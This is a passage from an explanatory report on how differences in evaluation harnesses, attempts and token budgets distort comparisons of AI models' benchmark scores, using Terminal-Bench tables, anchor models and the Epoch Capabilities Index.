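Two scores can still support a conclusion if all the known differences in evaluation setup favour the same model. Suppose model A scores 70% with one attempt and 1 million tokens, while model B scores 65% with the best of five attempts and 10 million tokens. Both differences favour B, so A would probably lead by more than 5 points under equal conditions. If A had received the extra attempts and tokens instead, its lead under equal conditions would probably be smaller than 5 points, and B might be ahead. If some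 differences favour A and others favour B, and nobody has measured their effects, the scores don't show which model is better.

### What an anchor model can reveal

An anchor model's scores show how much the change of setup affects that model. Suppose it scores 50% in one test and 55% in the other. Subtracting 5 points from every other score in the second test makes the results comparable only if the change of setup affects every model equally. It may not, because developers have good reason to build setups that suit their own models.

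OpenAI's launch tables show the problem. The following table compares four of their Terminal-Bench scores with results for the same models from another source:

| | OpenAI's table | Other source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, version 2.0 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5, version 2.0 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, version 2.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, version 2.1 | 88.0 | 83.4 | 4.6 |

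For version 2.0, OpenAI's figures come from AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*, and the others come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). Vals AI, which tests many companies' models, ran both models in Terminus 2. For version 2.1, OpenAI's figures come from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), and the others come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where each model ran in its native harness.

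Opus 4.7 scored only 0.9 points lower in Vals AI's setup than in OpenAI's, so a reader who used it as the anchor would have concluded that the two setups were almost equivalent. Subtracting 0.9 points from the score OpenAI reported for its own model, GPT-5.5, would then predict 81.8% in Terminus 2, but it scored 73.2%. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 13.3 points in OpenAI's table and by 4.7 points in Vals AI's.

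Scores in the same table can come from different setups, which may explain the pattern. OpenAI's figure for Opus 4.8 is identical to the leaderboard's Claude Code result, so OpenAI may have copied it. If OpenAI ran its own model with better tools or a bigger budget, the table mixes two setups but looks like a single test.

Anthropic also reported higher figures for its own models than others did. Its figure of 82.7% for Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 is 3.8 points above the one in OpenAI's table. The gap was 3.7 points for Mythos 5 but only 0.9 for Fable 5, so the anchor difference depends on which model the reader chooses, even among one company's models.

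Several anchors are therefore much better than one, particularly if they include a model from each developer. If their scores all shift by about the same amount, a correction is reasonable. If the shifts differ, their spread gives a rough idea of how wrong the correction could be. The best anchor for a developer's new model is usually that developer's previous model, because the two are likely to share tool formats and training methods.

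### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 5.5 lists the model at 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, measured Astra at 59.1% at max effort. Astra is an anchor here because both sources report a score for it, and the two scores are 1.2 points apart.

Artificial Analysis and Anthropic used the same version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 66 tasks three times and averaged the results. Anthropic's two figures are consistent with five attempts per task (219 and 191 successes out of 330), and no smaller number of attempts fits both. The two may also have used the same harness. Artificial Analysis switched from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent for this version, according to an announcement archived by The Code, a newsletter. Anthropic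 used mini-SWE-agent for its scores on version 2.1, but may have changed harness since.

A company can make a competitor's model look weak by testing it badly, but the anchor gives no sign that Anthropic did this to Astra. Replacing Anthropic's figure for Astra with the independent one reduces Opus 5.5's lead only from 8.5 points to 7.3.

But the close agreement doesn't prove that the setups are equivalent. Suppose Astra has an even chance of solving each task in one third of the set, and always or never solves each of the others. In 95% of cases, luck alone would then make the scores from two such tests differ by up to about 5 points. The observed difference is therefore compatible with Artificial Analysis's setup lowering Astra's score by as much as 4 points, or raising it by as much as 6, relative to the other setup.

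The anchor also provides no check on the 66.4% for Opus 5.5. In the earlier examples, the developer's figure for its own model was 0.9 to 9.5 points higher than another source's figure for that model, even when the two sources agreed about a competitor. Lowering 66.4% by those amounts gives 56.9% to 65.5%, which would put Opus 5.5 anywhere from about 2 points behind Astra's 59.1% to about 6 points ahead of it.

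Safeguards are one possible reason for such a gap. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.1 with its safety fallback switched on, and the benchmark includes security tasks. If Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without a fallback and Artificial Analysis tested it with one, the fallback would lower Opus 5.5's score but not Astra's, so an anchor from another company can't reveal the effect.

Later results suggest that adjusting Opus 5.5's score by the anchor difference would be a mistake. The adjustment predicts a score of 67.6% in Artificial Analysis's setup, which would have put Opus 5.5 first in the late-November standings in its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The top three there were Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. If those standings include Opus 5.5, it scored at most 64.1%, which is at least 3.5 points below the prediction and at most 5 points above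 the original Astra. The shortfall from the prediction could still be due to chance.

Two more comparisons suggest a smaller lead. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), both models ran in Terminus 2, and Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% to Astra's 87.27%. The difference is a third of one task, but the older version is so easy for these models that it could hide a real gap. Anthropic also writes in *Claude Opus 5.5* that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". Artificial Analysis measured 52.0% for Fable 5.1 on version 4.0, 7 points below Astra. Either terminal work is an exception to Anthropic's description, or Anthropic's setup gives higher scores to Claude models.

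These adjustments suggest that Opus 5.5 could score anywhere from about 2 points below Astra to 7 points above it in a neutral harness, and a modest lead seems most likely. The 8.5-point lead is a fair comparison only if Anthropic ran both models under the same conditions, and even then it applies only to that setup. A single run of Opus 5.5 by Artificial Analysis, with the settings stated, would be better evidence than any of these estimates.

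### Linking results through the Epoch Capabilities Index

Anchors can also connect different benchmarks. If enough models have scores on more than one benchmark, a statistical model can put all the models on a single scale, even though none has a score on every benchmark. School examiners use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers.

Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each AI model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

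expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The fitting procedure adjusts all these values together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the published ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature.

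An invented example with a slope of 1 shows how the link works. Model C has taken both benchmarks, while A and B have taken one each:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | |
| Model B | | 82% |
| Model C (anchor) | 50% | 73% |

Solving the formula for capability gives

capability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

where p is the score. On benchmark X, A is 0.49 units above C. On Y, B is 0.52 units above C. A and B are therefore almost equally capable, although their scores are 20 points apart, because Y is an easier test.

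If C's 73% on Y came from an unusually good harness, and C would have scored 63% in the harness B used, then B's true lead over C is 0.98 units. That puts B about half a unit ahead of A, a difference hidden by the anchor C's inflated score.

The formula has no term for the harness, so the fit has to attribute its effect to something else. If a harness raises one model's score from 60% to 70%, the capability implied by that score rises by

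[ln(0.7 / 0.3) − ln(0.6 / 0.4)] / slope = (0.85 − 0.41) / slope = 0.44 / slope

although the model hasn't changed. If every model on the benchmark had used the better harness, the fit would mostly treat the benchmark as easier instead. The error in comparing models is largest when some developers used a strong harness and others didn't.

The effect of a 10-point gain on estimated capability depends on the starting score. A rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.21 divided by the slope, almost three times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. Taken literally, Astra's change from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would add 6.4 divided by the slope. Scores close to 0% or 100% therefore need extra care, because a small harness effect there can look like a big change in capability.

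Combining many benchmarks limits how much any one score can distort the comparison. If a model has scores on ten equally informative benchmarks and a strong harness raises only one score, the model's index value rises by roughly a tenth of 0.44 divided by the slope. Averaging doesn't help if the developer used strong harnesses on every benchmark.

One remedy is to add a harness term:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability + harness effect − difficulty))

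Zhang and colleagues cite work by Ge and colleagues (2026) that divides an agent's ability into separate model and harness components in this way. The data must include models that ran in more than one harness. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows why:

| | Native harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

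Without the right-hand column, nobody could tell whether GPT-5.5 is the better model or Codex the better harness, since raising one estimate and lowering the other would fit the data equally well. That column links the results because both models were run in Terminus 2. On the scale inside the logistic function, Codex adds 0.34 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Code adds 0.18 to Fable 5. But each estimate rests on one model, so it mixes the harness's general effect with its interaction with that model. Separating the two effects would require running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code or Fable 5 in Codex.

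The index remains useful for following broad progress, where differences between models are much larger than most harness effects. It is less useful for comparing two closely matched models, or for measuring anything where the harness matters. Starace cites Gringras and Salahshoor's (2026) audit of 4,766 evaluation papers, which found that the median paper was 10.85 index points behind the frontier at the time of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor treat this distance as an elicitation gap. But if the frontier models' published scores came from better harnesses, some of those points are due to the harness, and the index can't be used to work out how many.

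### Rankings and scores

The order of the models may still be right even when the exact size of a difference is unreliable. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, predictions of absolute scores got worse when the harness changed, but the rank order stayed stable. Hardy and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

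This seems to conflict with the reversals in other experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of their three models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum with three harnesses, because two models can't swap places between all three pairs of harnesses. But it is less remarkable than it sounds, because random rankings would produce 4.5 reversals on average.

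The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups of models. Zhang and colleagues' three models were nearly equal, so a small harness effect could easily reorder them. The other finding covers more than 70 configurations, many of which are probably far apart. Spearman's correlation is a common measure of agreement between rankings. If each of 70 ranked models swaps places with a neighbour, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.999, but it falls to 0.5 if two neighbours swap in a list of three.

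A stable ranking across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how any two adjacent models compare. For example, GPT-5.5 scores 0.3 points higher than Fable 5 when each runs in its native harness, but 2.2 points lower when both run in Terminus 2. The leaderboard reports a margin of error of about 2 points for each score, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Rankings also hold up better on some kinds of tasks than on others. Hardy and colleagues estimated much lower agreement between harnesses for web tasks than for reproducing scientific papers. A published ranking is safest to use when the models' scores are far apart and someone has tested the benchmark in several harnesses. Even a stable ranking can't show whether the top model has crossed a fixed danger threshold, because a better harness could raise every model's score without changing the order.
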